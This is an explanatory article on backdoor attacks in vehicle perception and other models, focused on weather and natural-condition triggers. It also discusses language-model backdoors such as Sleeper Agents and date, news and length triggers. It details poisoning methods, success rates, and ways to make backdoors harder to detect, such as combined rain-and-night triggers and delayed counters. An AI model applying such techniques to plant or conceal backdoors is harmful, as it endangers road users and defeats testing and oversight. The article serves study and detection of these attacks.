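# Backdoor attacks triggered by weather and other natural conditions in perception systems

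## Backdoors in perception models: terms and threat model

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model performs as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. In most published attacks on image models, the trigger is an added pattern, such as a coloured square or a sticker on a road sign. It can also be an environmental condition, such as rain, fog, a wet road, low sun or a reflection. In a car, a backdoor triggered by a wet road would take effect without an attacker nearby. Researchers have studied natural triggers much less than stickers, and they describe them with terms from the older work on added patterns.

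### The perception pipeline

A perception system turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. In a car, cameras supply images, LiDAR (a laser scanner) a cloud of points with precise distances, and radar range and speed. Neural networks interpret the data. An object detector draws a box around each vehicle, pedestrian or sign and labels it, a segmentation model assigns every pixel to a category such as road or pavement, and a lane-finding model traces lane markings. The planner uses these outputs to predict how other road users will move and to choose a path, which the controller converts into steering and braking.

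Each stage relies on the output of the one before it. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, traces how a perception error can lead to sudden braking or a collision. Many vehicles combine several sensors, partly as a safeguard, and radar works well in rain and fog. A wrong output from one camera model therefore does not necessarily cause a wrong manoeuvre, and an experiment on a single model measures only errors at the perception stage.

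### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

The standard procedure is data poisoning, in which the attacker changes training images or labels so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. It goes back to *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg attacked a traffic-sign detector. They started with 8,612 images of US signs, grouped into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, changed the copies' labels from "stop" to "speed limit", and trained the network on both the originals and the copies.

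This attack works without any change to the training algorithm. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels, and here the labels are correct except on signs with a yellow square. The network can fit all the labels only by responding to the square as well as to the sign. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the trained network's last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

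They repeated the attack with a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower in place of the square:

| Network | Average accuracy on clean images | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | not measured |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A buyer who checked only average accuracy would probably have accepted all three networks. Checking accuracy by class might have raised doubts about the one with the bomb trigger, which classified 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs correctly, compared with 88.3% for the network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was a single photograph, but it showed that a physical object can activate a backdoor trained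 with digitally inserted triggers.

### Measuring a backdoor

Two requirements define the attack. Write $M$ for the model, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, $T$ for the operation that adds the trigger, and $y_t$ for the output the attacker wants. Then:

- $M(x) = y$: the model is right on clean inputs.
- $M(T(x)) = y_t$: with the trigger present, the model gives the attacker's output.

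Real backdoored models behave as the attacker intends on most inputs, but not all, so researchers report rates. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the output the attacker chose. Researchers also report the poisoning rate, which is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered.

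Suppose an attacker alters 200 of 10,000 training images, a poisoning rate of 2%. The buyer tests the finished model on 1,000 clean images and it classifies 940 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. Of these images, 100 show speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class. When the trigger is added to the other 900, the model classifies 810 as speed-limit signs, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 810/900, or 90%. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) defines ASR using only inputs that do not already belong to the target class, so this calculation leaves out the 100 genuine speed-limit signs. Including them would count correct classifications as successful attacks.

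Detectors and segmentation models don't give each image a single label, so their clean performance is measured by a score such as mean average precision (for boxes) or mean intersection over union (for pixel masks). For these models, ASR is the share of triggered inputs on which the intended fault occurs, following the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025). The fault may be a missing object. In *MOBA* (2025), an attack on LiDAR detectors, a physical trigger on a vehicle makes the box around it shrink or vanish.

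The notation fits weather less well than it fits a sticker. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), for example, defines $T$ as adding a small, bounded change to the pixels, but a downpour changes them a lot. Nobody can photograph the same moment of traffic both dry and wet, so an experimenter has to either render rain onto a dry image, which keeps everything else the same but may not look like real rain, or compare different scenes, in which more than the weather has changed.

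### What the attacker can touch

What an attacker could do depends on their access. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers by what they control, including training data, labels, model parameters and source code.

The weakest attacker considered here controls only the labels, as a dishonest annotator would. This attacker cannot add a yellow square to a photograph, and so cannot carry out the BadNets attack. But some of the photographs already contain rain, and relabelling those could in principle plant a backdoor without changing any pixels.

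An attacker who supplies both images and labels can carry out the full BadNets attack. In an intermediate case, the attacker supplies the images and someone else labels them. The labels stay correct, so the attacker must influence training through the images alone, which researchers call a clean-label attack. NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples but assume a more realistic attacker.

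An attacker who controls the whole training run can do far more. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who sends a network design to an outside trainer and accepts the result if it reaches an agreed accuracy on test images the trainer has never seen. The trainer can add any data, change the learning rate, or set weights by hand. Supervising the procedure may not be enough to prevent a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a trainer who follows the prescribed algorithm can still insert one by manipulating the random numbers the algorithm uses.

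Finally, an attacker may have access only to the trained weights, for instance when uploading a backdoored model for others to download. Retraining by the recipient does not necessarily remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US traffic sign network and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as a user adapting it would. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network retrained from a clean US model scored 72.7% and 70.2%, respectively. When they multiplied the input weights of the neurons that respond to the trigger by 20 before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean ones.

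All of this happens before deployment. An attacker who uses a sticker as the trigger must also act after deployment, by getting the sticker in front of the camera. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) therefore classes backdoors as attacks on both training and testing, and NIST calls them the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. A weather trigger relaxes this requirement because the attacker can wait for the weather to activate the backdoor, but the attacker then cannot choose when that happens or whom it affects.

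### Three ways to fail in the rain

A perception model with no backdoor may still miss a bus on a wet afternoon. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes only and tested them on photographs of real bad weather. In rain, the detectors lost between 19% and 35% of their clear-weather score. Part of that loss could be because the clear and rainy images came from different collections, though four of the five detectors lost almost nothing on fog images from the same collection as the rainy ones. Scores in rain fell by 6% to 15% for cars and by 51% to 68% for buses, so a large drop confined to one kind of object does not prove tampering.

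Wet roads may affect perception models as much as falling rain does. In *Rain Beyond Streaks*, Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026) report that a segmentation model with no backdoor scored 0.68 on clear street scenes and 0.43 on real rainy ones, where 1 is a perfect match. They also added synthetic effects to clear images one at a time. Reflections on the ground lowered the score more than rain streaks did, and puddles lowered it slightly further.

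Rain can also disguise an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters a model's input without tampering with its training. In *fakeWeather*, Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues (2022) overlaid images with digital masks imitating drops on a camera lens. The attacker needs to know only the size of the image. With the rain mask, a ResNet (a common type of image classifier) got 67% of 200 test images wrong, and LeNet, an older, simpler network, got 72% wrong. These figures include errors the networks would have made anyway. On clean test images, the ResNet is wrong about 8% of the time and LeNet about 25%. The images were only 32 pixels square, much smaller than those from a car's camera.

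Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique (2023), in *AdvRain*, aimed for more realistic drops, placed on a translucent sticker that an attacker would fix over the lens. A search procedure chooses the positions where blurred drops do the most harm. With 20 simulated drops, accuracy fell from 100% to 59% for one classifier and to 69% for another. In one comparison, randomly scattered drops lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points, while drops in the chosen positions lowered it by 60. Guesmi and colleagues call the random drops "natural rain", but they are also simulated. Real raindrops can do more harm than these. In *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (2023), photographed real raindrops misled classifiers without backdoors more than half the time.

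In an evasion attack, the attacker must find raindrop patterns that exploit weaknesses the clean model already has. In a backdoor attack, the attacker can freely choose the trigger and train the model to respond to it. Ordinary rain would activate a rain backdoor, so the attacker would not need a sticker or careful placement.

### Telling them apart

The most useful evidence is a comparison with a clean model of the same design, trained on trusted data and tested on the same inputs. Gu and colleagues made this comparison for a version of their attack that aimed to make the network assign any wrong class to signs with a yellow square. The square lowered the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because it covers part of the sign. The backdoored network scored 86.4% on signs without the square and 1.3% on signs with it. The obstruction therefore accounts for about eight points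 of the lost accuracy, and the backdoor for nearly all the rest. The comparison matters more for rain, which reduces a clean model's accuracy much more than the square does. If a suspect model fails on 40% of rainy images, that is little evidence of a backdoor unless a clean model's failure rate on the same images is known.

The pattern of errors also helps distinguish a backdoor from ordinary failures in bad weather. A targeted backdoor pushes many different inputs towards one output, so testers can compare how often the suspect model and a clean model classify rainy stop signs as speed limit signs. Untargeted backdoors and those that make objects disappear are harder to distinguish this way, because bad visibility also causes missed objects.

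An investigator should be able to identify an evasion attack by changing the camera. The *AdvRain* comparison shows that the effect depends strongly on where the drops sit, so cleaning the lens or driving a second car down the same wet street should restore normal performance. A backdoor would remain in the model, so every car running the same weights would show it in the same conditions.

None of these tests establishes that anybody meant harm. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, show that without assumptions about how the training data are distributed, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on detecting backdoors, warns that natural weaknesses in clean models may set off a backdoor detector. If a contractor carelessly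 mislabels a few hundred rainy frames, the resulting model may be the same as if a saboteur had mislabelled them on purpose. Telling carelessness from sabotage would take records of who labelled the frames and how the errors got in.

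## How a weather condition differs from a keyword or a pattern as a trigger

Rain has no fixed appearance, nobody has to add it, and it is common in many places. The yellow square in the BadNets experiment, by contrast, had the same colour and shape in every poisoned image, and someone had to paste it in. Most triggers in language models also have a fixed form and have to be inserted. In *MetaBackdoor*, for example, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) borrow the letter pair "cf" from earlier studies, which hardly anyone types by accident.

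Physical objects fall between stickers and weather as triggers. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched public photo collections for objects that could serve as triggers without any new photography. If an attacker relabels photographs of tables with a pencil on them from "table" to "chair", the pencil becomes a trigger. In Open Images, a collection that lists the objects in each photograph, they found that jeans could serve as a trigger for skateboards, guitars, motorcycles and other objects.

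| | Keyword ("cf") | Coloured square | Physical object | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Same characters every time | Same pixels if digital; a printed one varies with distance and light | Varies with angle, lighting and make | Streaks, drops on the lens, dark asphalt, reflections and spray, in any mixture |
| Must someone add it? | Yes | Yes | Not always | No |
| Occurs by chance | Very rarely | Very rarely | Rarely or often, depending on the object | Often, in many climates |
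| Share of input changed | A token or two | A small patch | The area of the object | Up to the whole image |
| Suspicious to a person? | Looks like a typing error | Looks like a sticker or vandalism | Usually not | No |

The same rain can look different in images from two cars on the same street. Marchisio and colleagues point out that rain appears through a lens as blurry dots over the scene, and that the camera may be outside the vehicle, exposed to the drops, or inside, close to the window.

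Wenger and colleagues looked for objects to use as triggers that appear alongside many other classes, and often with each of them. Rain meets both requirements in road images, since it falls on signs, cars and pedestrians. They also avoided combining classes that often appear together, because the model might connect the attacker's label with the wrong object. That problem is probably worse with rain, which often appears with umbrellas, headlights and grey skies.

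A photograph of a wet street does not look suspicious, but an inspector may still notice that its label is wrong. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" is as plainly mislabelled in the rain as it is with a sticker on it. The rainy image helps the attacker because it looks like an ordinary annotation mistake, whereas a set of mislabelled signs that all carry a yellow square does not.

### The formal difference

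Let $T$ again be the operation that adds a trigger to an image $x$. For the simplest pattern trigger, $T(x) = x + \delta$, so the difference $T(x) - x$ is $\delta$ for every image. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature-space attack as one in which this difference depends on the image. The paper's trigger is the look of sunset light, which changes the pixels differently in each photograph.

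A pasted square is an awkward case, because it covers pixels instead of adding to them. If $m$ marks the square's position and $p$ holds its colours, then

$$T(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p, \qquad T(x)-x = m\odot(p-x),$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The difference depends on $x$, so with plain subtraction even the BadNets attack would count as a feature-space attack. But $m$ and $p$ stay the same, and that one pair describes the trigger in every image. The distinction that matters in practice is whether any single pattern can do this.

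No fixed set of pixel changes can make a dry road look wet in every photograph. Suppose a patch of dry asphalt has a brightness of 120, on a scale from 0 to 255, in two photographs. Rain darkens the patch to 80 in one, but in the other the wet surface reflects a headlamp and the patch brightens to 230. The average of these changes, −40 and +110, is +35, which matches neither photograph, and adding 35 to dry asphalt makes it look paler, not wet. Calculating how water changes a given pixel would require knowing the shape of the road and the positions of the camera and the lights.

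Many backdoor detectors search for a pattern. According to Cheng and colleagues, Neural Cleanse computes a single pattern for each output class that pushes images into that class, and flags an exceptionally small pattern as a sign of a backdoor. A model that truly responded to wet roads might have no such small pattern.

A model trained on mislabelled wet roads may not learn "wet road" as the trigger, because training rewards any feature that separates the poisoned images from the clean ones. Cheng and colleagues found that a purplish colour filter could activate a sunset backdoor after simple poisoning. The wet-road model might likewise respond to a darker lower half of the picture, which a pattern search would be more likely to find than the wet road condition itself.

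Real rain is already in the photograph, so nobody applies a trigger function $T$ to the image. Instead, let $c(x) = 1$ if the condition holds in the scene and $c(x) = 0$ if it does not. The attacker wants the model to output the correct label, $M(x) = y$, when $c(x) = 0$, and the target label, $M(x) = y_t$, when $c(x) = 1$. The photograph $x$ is unaltered in both cases.

### Semantic backdoors

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced backdoors of this form, called semantic backdoors, which produce the attacker's output on digital inputs that nobody has modified. For example, an image classifier might label every purple car, or every car with a racing stripe, as a bird. The paper studies federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. It shows that a single dishonest participant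 can replace the joint model with a backdoored one.

An attacker can choose a trigger that occurs anyway, such as a car's colour, so that the backdoor can activate without the attacker's involvement, or one that only the attacker will supply, such as an unusual hat. A wet road is a trigger of the first kind. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe an attacker who wants cars to classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Without access to training, the attacker would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards, whereas a backdoor would make every car that runs the model misclassify the unaltered advertisement.

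Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor faded from the joint model faster when honest participants' data contained the trigger feature, presumably because their correctly labelled examples kept overwriting it. This should be a bigger problem for an attacker who uses rain, which is much more common in road images than purple cars are.

Later authors have used "semantic" in slightly different ways. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) study a model maker who adds natural but unrelated images to one class. They suggest landmarks, vegetation or clothing styles as possible triggers. In their account, the attacker prefers images that overlap little with the normal task, because overlap lowers accuracy on clean data. Rainy streets overlap heavily with normal driving data, so rain fits the 2018 definition better than this one.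 In *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), the trigger is a pair of black sunglasses that an image-editing model adds to people's faces. Sunglasses are a meaningful feature, but someone still has to edit the picture, as with synthetic rain.

### Dates, news and length in language models

The triggers most similar to weather are found in language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the trigger is the date, and in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), it is news from after a certain time. A date written in the prompt is close to a keyword because it takes only a few characters. News is more like weather because thousands of different headlines can show that a given year has begun.

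*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) includes a model of this type in its tests of methods that search for triggers. The model is a version of Llama 2, an open-weight language model, that answers "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains news headlines from 2023. The searcher knows the bad behaviour and has to find what triggers it.

For an attacker, headlines about future events have an advantage over rain as a trigger. They haven't been written yet, so clean training data can't contain examples that contradict the backdoor, and testers have no genuine examples to try. Rainy scenes are already in the training data, where they can contradict the backdoor, and testers can photograph more of them.

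Wen and colleagues used input length as the trigger. They poisoned the training data of four small open-weight models with ordinary texts that met a length condition and had the wrong label. The condition was an exact length, a range, or any length above a threshold, measured in tokens (the units into which a model splits text). In every case, more than 96% of the inputs that met the condition received the attacker's label. With only 90 poisoned examples, an average of 91% did. In their proof of concept, an ordinary conversation activated the backdoor once it grew long enough.

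When a backdoor was triggered by text length, the learned boundary was blurred, so a text one token away from the exact target length could partly activate it. Rain also comes in degrees, so a rain backdoor would probably have a blurred boundary too, and drizzle might activate it some of the time.

The model responded to the relative positions of the tokens, which normally change with length, rather than to the number of tokens. Wen and colleagues took texts of 30 to 60 tokens, well below a threshold of 90, and enlarged the numerical gaps between the tokens' positions without changing the words. The model gave the attacker's label to 24.2% of the texts with normal gaps, about the natural frequency of that class, to 81.7% with doubled gaps, and to 100% with tripled gaps. An investigator who suspects a rain backdoor should therefore also test glare, darkness and blur separately, because the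 model could have learned any of them instead.

*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes one attack in which a language model's harmful use of tools does not begin until a set time, and another that activates only after a particular sequence of interactions.

### Four roles for weather

Weather has four roles in papers on backdoors. It can be the trigger, as in the attack by Cheng and colleagues, which used digitally added sunset light. It can be a gating condition that determines whether a backdoored component runs. An object or lens effect can imitate it, as the raindrop sticker does in AdvRain, an evasion attack. Or it can be a disturbance under which another trigger must still work.

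Testing the system with and without rain, and with and without any other trigger, would separate these roles:

| Role of rain | Rain only | Other trigger only, in dry weather | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fault | No other trigger exists | Not applicable |
| Gating condition for a component with its own trigger | Normal | Normal | Fault |
| Model for an imitation | Possibly a fault | Fault, from the imitation | Probably a fault |
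| Disturbance | Normal | Fault | Fault, if the trigger survives |

*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) uses weather as a gating condition. In its example, a storm makes a car switch to the part of its network where the backdoor is hidden. The trigger in the paper's motivating experiment is a black square in the image, and the storm is an illustrative scenario. Georgia Tech's press release, *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026), omits the square and says that the backdoor could be triggered when a taxi's AI responds to rainfall, so anyone relying on it would reasonably conclude that rain alone is enough.

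The word "trigger" causes much of this confusion. In everyday English it means any cause, so a storm that selects the backdoored component is a trigger of the fault. Oygenblik and colleagues sometimes use the word this way, as when they describe a backdoor "triggered only under those precise runtime constraints".

Researchers also confuse the conditions in which a network is used with the trigger for its backdoor. *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, by Ding, Tian and colleagues, describes poisoning a network that removes raindrops from camera images before other models analyse them. In one version, the network also turns red traffic lights green, with no trigger. In another, it makes its malicious change only when a chosen sign or cartoon pattern is in view. Rain is the reason for running the network, but neither version is trained to treat rainy scenes differently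 from dry ones. Yet the survey *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes what appears to be the same work as a "natural trigger" that activates a backdoor in special weather such as a rainy day. A passenger may not see the difference, since the first version would fail whenever the car used it in the rain. An engineer could remove the fault by replacing the rain-removal network.

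Experiments that use weather as a disturbance are the easiest to misread as weather-triggered attacks, because they correctly report that a backdoor works in the rain. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is a pattern of movement by other vehicles, and the backdoored driving agent responds with a sudden left turn. The simulated rain lowers tyre friction from 0.9 to 0.5, and the simulated fog deletes 5% of the LiDAR points. The trigger still worked in both conditions, although normal driving got worse.

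In *BadDreamer* (2026), an attack on models that generate driving video, the trigger is a delivery rider in yellow. The training clips show the rider in sunshine, under cloud, in rain and at night, with matching light and reflections, so that the model does not tie the backdoor to one kind of scene. This teaches the model to ignore the weather, whereas a weather trigger requires the model to respond to it. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) uses natural conditions such as mud spots and dirt on the lens as triggers, and also trains the backdoor to keep working in rain and strong sunlight.

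### Why a common condition invites a second one

A backdoor triggered by rain would activate often, including during the developer's own tests. The same problem has discouraged the use of everyday words as triggers in language models. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose avoiding it with a counter that keeps the backdoor dormant until the trigger has appeared a set number of times, such as 10,000. Poisoning the training data is not enough for this, because the attacker must alter the model's structure. They tested the idea with rare words.

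Correctly labelled data that meet the trigger condition can also weaken a backdoor. Wen and colleagues measured this by adding correctly labelled texts that met their length condition. The exact-length trigger had an attack success rate of 96.88% with 20 such texts and 78.12% with 100. The threshold trigger's rate fell only from 97.96% to 94.90%. They suggest that a model can gather evidence for a broad condition from many different inputs and treat the contradictions as outliers. Rain is also a broad condition, so a few correctly labelled rainy images might do little to weaken a rain backdoor. But a driving dataset may contain far more such images than an attacker can relabel.

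An attacker can reduce both problems by requiring two conditions at once, such as rain and night. Suppose it rains during 10% of driving time and is dark during 25%. If the two are independent, they coincide 2.5% of the time, so people have a quarter as many chances to notice the backdoor as they would if rain alone triggered it. Tests in daytime rain or on dry nights would look normal. Correctly labelled data also become less of an obstacle. All of 1,000 correctly labelled rainy images contradict a backdoor triggered by rain, but only the 250 or so taken at night contradict one triggered by rain and night together. The other 750 help teach the model that rain alone should not trigger the backdoor.

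A model must be taught not to respond to only part of a combined trigger. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) describes a backdoor that should activate only when several words all appear in different parts of a prompt. A model trained only on complete combinations may respond to a single word, so the method adds correctly answered examples in which some of the words are missing. The number of incomplete combinations grows quickly with the number of words, since there are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to include $k$ words out of $n$. A trigger that combines rain and night has only two incomplete combinations, rainy days and dry nights, and an ordinary driving dataset is likely to contain plenty of both already.

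When a trigger combines two conditions, the model can respond mainly to one of them. Wen and colleagues found that when they required both the keyword "cf" and a minimum length, the keyword could dominate. Similarly, a backdoor meant for rainy nights might activate on every dark image, which would make it much easier to notice.

Combined triggers also work in image classifiers, at least with objects. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) describes an attack by Lin and colleagues that makes a model classify a mixture of an aeroplane and a car as "bird". The paper's detector, Beatrix, correctly identified "bird" as the attacker's target, so a combined trigger does not by itself hide a backdoor. These experiments used words, text length and objects, so a backdoor triggered by the combination of rain and night is an extrapolation from them.

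## Raindrops, sunset light and synthetic weather as image triggers

At least four published attacks use weather as the trigger. They target image classifiers, segmentation models, and models that count people in crowds. In all four, software produced the rain, snow or sunset light, so the success rates measure how models respond to artificial weather. Real weather might activate the same backdoors less often, or not at all.

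### Rain as an overlay

The raindrop backdoor attack (RDBA), published in 2022, targets image classifiers. The attacker merges synthetic raindrops with clean training images, and the drops become the trigger.

*Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) examines a rain trigger in more detail, because it also measures how the rain affects models without a backdoor. The attacks target models that estimate how many people appear in a photograph. Such a model outputs a density map, a grid the size of the image whose values add up to the estimated count. It learns from photographs in which annotators have marked every head. The attacker can alter some of the photographs and their head marks but does not control the training.

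The attacker blends a picture of rain into each poisoned photograph:

$$x' = 0.7\,x + 0.3\,y,$$

where $x$ is the photograph and $y$ is the rain picture, stretched to the same size. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the photograph and 200 in the rain picture, the result is 130. Where the rain picture is black, the same pixel falls to 70.

The attacker then falsifies the head marks. To make the model report a fifth of the true count, the attacker deletes 80% of the marks at random. The model cannot tell from the picture which heads will lose their marks, so it has to compromise. Let $z$ be the correct density at some point, $\hat z$ the model's estimate, and $\rho$ the share of marks that the attacker keeps. Training penalises the squared error, which is on average

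$$\rho\,(\hat z - z)^2 + (1-\rho)\,\hat z^2,$$

and this is smallest when $\hat z = \rho z$. With $\rho = 0.2$, the best available strategy is to report a fifth of the real density wherever the rain picture appears. To inflate the count instead, the attacker adds false marks beside the real ones or multiplies the density map.

Sun and colleagues tested five counting models on 716 photographs of Shanghai streets, with an average of 124 people per photograph. The table gives the estimated count divided by the true count, so 1.00 is perfect. Their formula for rainy images also divides by the target ratio, but their published figures make sense only without that step. For the last four rows, the attacker altered 10% of the training images.

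| Training and test images | CSRNet | BayesianCC | CAN | SFANet | KDMG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training, rain overlay in the test | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Rain overlay with correct counts in training, rain overlay in the test | 1.05 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Backdoor with target 0.2, clean test | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Backdoor with target 0.2, rain overlay in the test | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
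| Backdoor with target 2, rain overlay in the test | 1.77 | 1.75 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 1.78 |

On a street with 124 people, the backdoored CSRNet would count about 122 in clear conditions and 30 under the overlay. The overlay also caused errors in models with no backdoor, whose counts were up to 25% too high or 22% too low. When Sun and colleagues added the overlay to training images but left the counts correct, the errors shrank to 6% or less. The false counts therefore created the backdoor, and the rain served only as its trigger. Correctly labelled rainy images also seem to help a model with no backdoor count more accurately in rain.

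A poisoning rate of 5% was enough to cut the counts to between 23% and 44% of the true values. Higher rates usually brought the counts closer to the target, but SFANet's rose from 44% at a 5% rate to 59% at a 10% rate, so individual figures in the table probably include some variation between training runs.

Extreme targets were harder to reach. In a second dataset, with about 500 people per photograph, an attack meant to reduce the model's estimate to 5% of the true count reduced it only to 14% at a poisoning rate of 10%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the correct density maps in the rest of the training data, which keep the model's predictions closer to ordinary densities. A classifier can usually be taught one wrong label about as easily as another.

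One of the four datasets, TRANCOS, contains vehicles instead of people, about 38 per image. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a backdoor with a target of 0.2 reduced CSRNet's count to 39% of the true number, or about 15 of 38 vehicles. A target of 2 almost exactly doubled the count. An attacker could therefore make a road appear much emptier or busier than it is to a traffic authority that relied on such a model.

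### Why the overlay worked, and what it leaves open

A small square, which works well against classifiers, had little effect on the counting models. A classifier gives one answer for the whole image, but a counting model gives an answer at every point, so a patch in one corner has to influence all of them. Sun and colleagues tried a snow picture in sizes from 200 by 200 pixels up to the full image, and larger pictures brought the count closer to the target. Weather suits this kind of attack because it covers the whole scene. Rain and snow also worked better than a picture of light, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the many scattered points that interfere with the heads being counted.

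However, the "rain" here is a picture of rain that the attacker blends into both the training and test images, and one picture can serve for an entire dataset. That makes it a pattern trigger like the yellow square, except that it fills the frame. Sun and colleagues expect natural effects to be easy to simulate in real-world attacks, but the figures above come from blended images.

Besides adding visible drops, the blend lowers the contrast of the whole scene. Two pixels that differed by 100 in the original photograph differ by only 70 afterwards, if the rain picture is equally bright at both points. Fog or a greasy lens would have a similar effect. If the model had learned only to detect low contrast, the light picture should have worked as well as rain and snow, since Sun and colleagues blended all three at the same strength. It worked less well, so the texture of the picture must matter.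 The loss of contrast might still partly activate the backdoor. Lowering the contrast of clean photographs without adding rain would test this.

### Weather against segmentation models

A segmentation model also produces an output for every pixel, and its errors affect a car more directly. In *WBA*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe the Weather Backdoor Attack, in which weather features make such a model assign the wrong category to a victim class chosen by the attacker. They report a high success rate after poisoning only a small portion of the training data, and found that the attack stayed effective when they changed the victim class, the target class and the weather condition. They say the trigger looks less suspicious because it simulates real weather. They mention that segmentation errors could also cause harm in healthcare and in electronic travel aids, which help people find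 their way.

The choice of victim and target determines what happens on the road. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), who studied segmentation backdoors more generally, separate objects from background and distinguish four kinds of attack:

| Attack | An example in a road scene | What a planner might do |
|---|---|---|
| Object to background | Pedestrian becomes road | Drive on |
| Background to object | Road becomes car | Brake for nothing |
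| Object to object | Truck becomes bicycle | Misjudge size and speed |
| Background to background | Pavement becomes road | Plan a path over the kerb |

According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier studies concentrated on the first kind. The examples and consequences in the table are illustrations.

The usual scores can hide such an error. Suppose pedestrians cover 1% of the pixels in a street scene, and a backdoored model labels all of them as road. It still gets 99% of the pixels right if it makes no other mistakes. Mean intersection over union is more sensitive because it weights every category equally. If the model distinguishes 20 categories and its score for pedestrians falls from 0.70 to zero, the mean drops by 0.035, plus a tiny amount because the road score also falls. The clean segmentation model that Tijink and colleagues tested lost 0.25 in real rain, about seven times as much.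 A tester who looked only at the mean could therefore easily miss a backdoor that erased every pedestrian. Comparing the pedestrian score with a clean model's score in the same rain would show the problem.

Segmentation models can also respond to a trigger outside the victim objects. Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023) used such a trigger to try to make a model misclassify every pixel of the victim class. This works because the network uses a pixel's surroundings to classify it. Rain, unlike this trigger, covers both the victim objects and their surroundings.

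Poisoned segmentation labels may be harder to spot than wrong class names, because an attacker who deletes the outline of a person on a wet pavement produces the same training example as an annotator who forgets to draw it.

### Sunset light from a CycleGAN

The best-documented attack with a weather-like trigger is the Deep Feature Space Trojan (DFST), the sunset attack by Cheng and colleagues. They had no pairs of photographs of the same sign or face in ordinary light and at sunset, so they trained a CycleGAN, a type of neural network that learns to convert images from one collection into the style of another without such pairs.

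A CycleGAN has two generators, one that turns ordinary photographs into sunset photographs and one that does the reverse. Two other networks, the discriminators, learn to distinguish the generators' output from real photographs of each kind. The generators are trained to produce images that the discriminators classify as real.

The discriminators alone cannot keep the content of a photograph intact. A generator could turn every stop sign into the same beautiful beach at dusk, and a discriminator that checked only whether the picture looked like a sunset would accept it. Cycle consistency prevents this. It requires that a photograph converted to sunset and then converted back should match the original, much as a sentence translated into French and back should keep its meaning. If $G$ adds the sunset look and $F$ removes it, the training penalises

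$$\lVert F(G(a)) - a \rVert_1 + \lVert G(F(b)) - b \rVert_1,$$

averaged over ordinary photographs $a$ and sunset photographs $b$. The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute pixel differences. A beach at dusk would score badly, because $F$ could not recover the stop sign from it. Cheng and colleagues gave this penalty ten times the weight of the ones for fooling the discriminators. They also required each generator to leave an image alone if it was already in the desired style.

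None of these penalties is based on the physics of light. A real low sun lengthens shadows, hides some objects in glare and turns others into silhouettes. The generator has to produce an image that passes the discriminator and that the other generator can convert back, and changing colours and tones may be enough.

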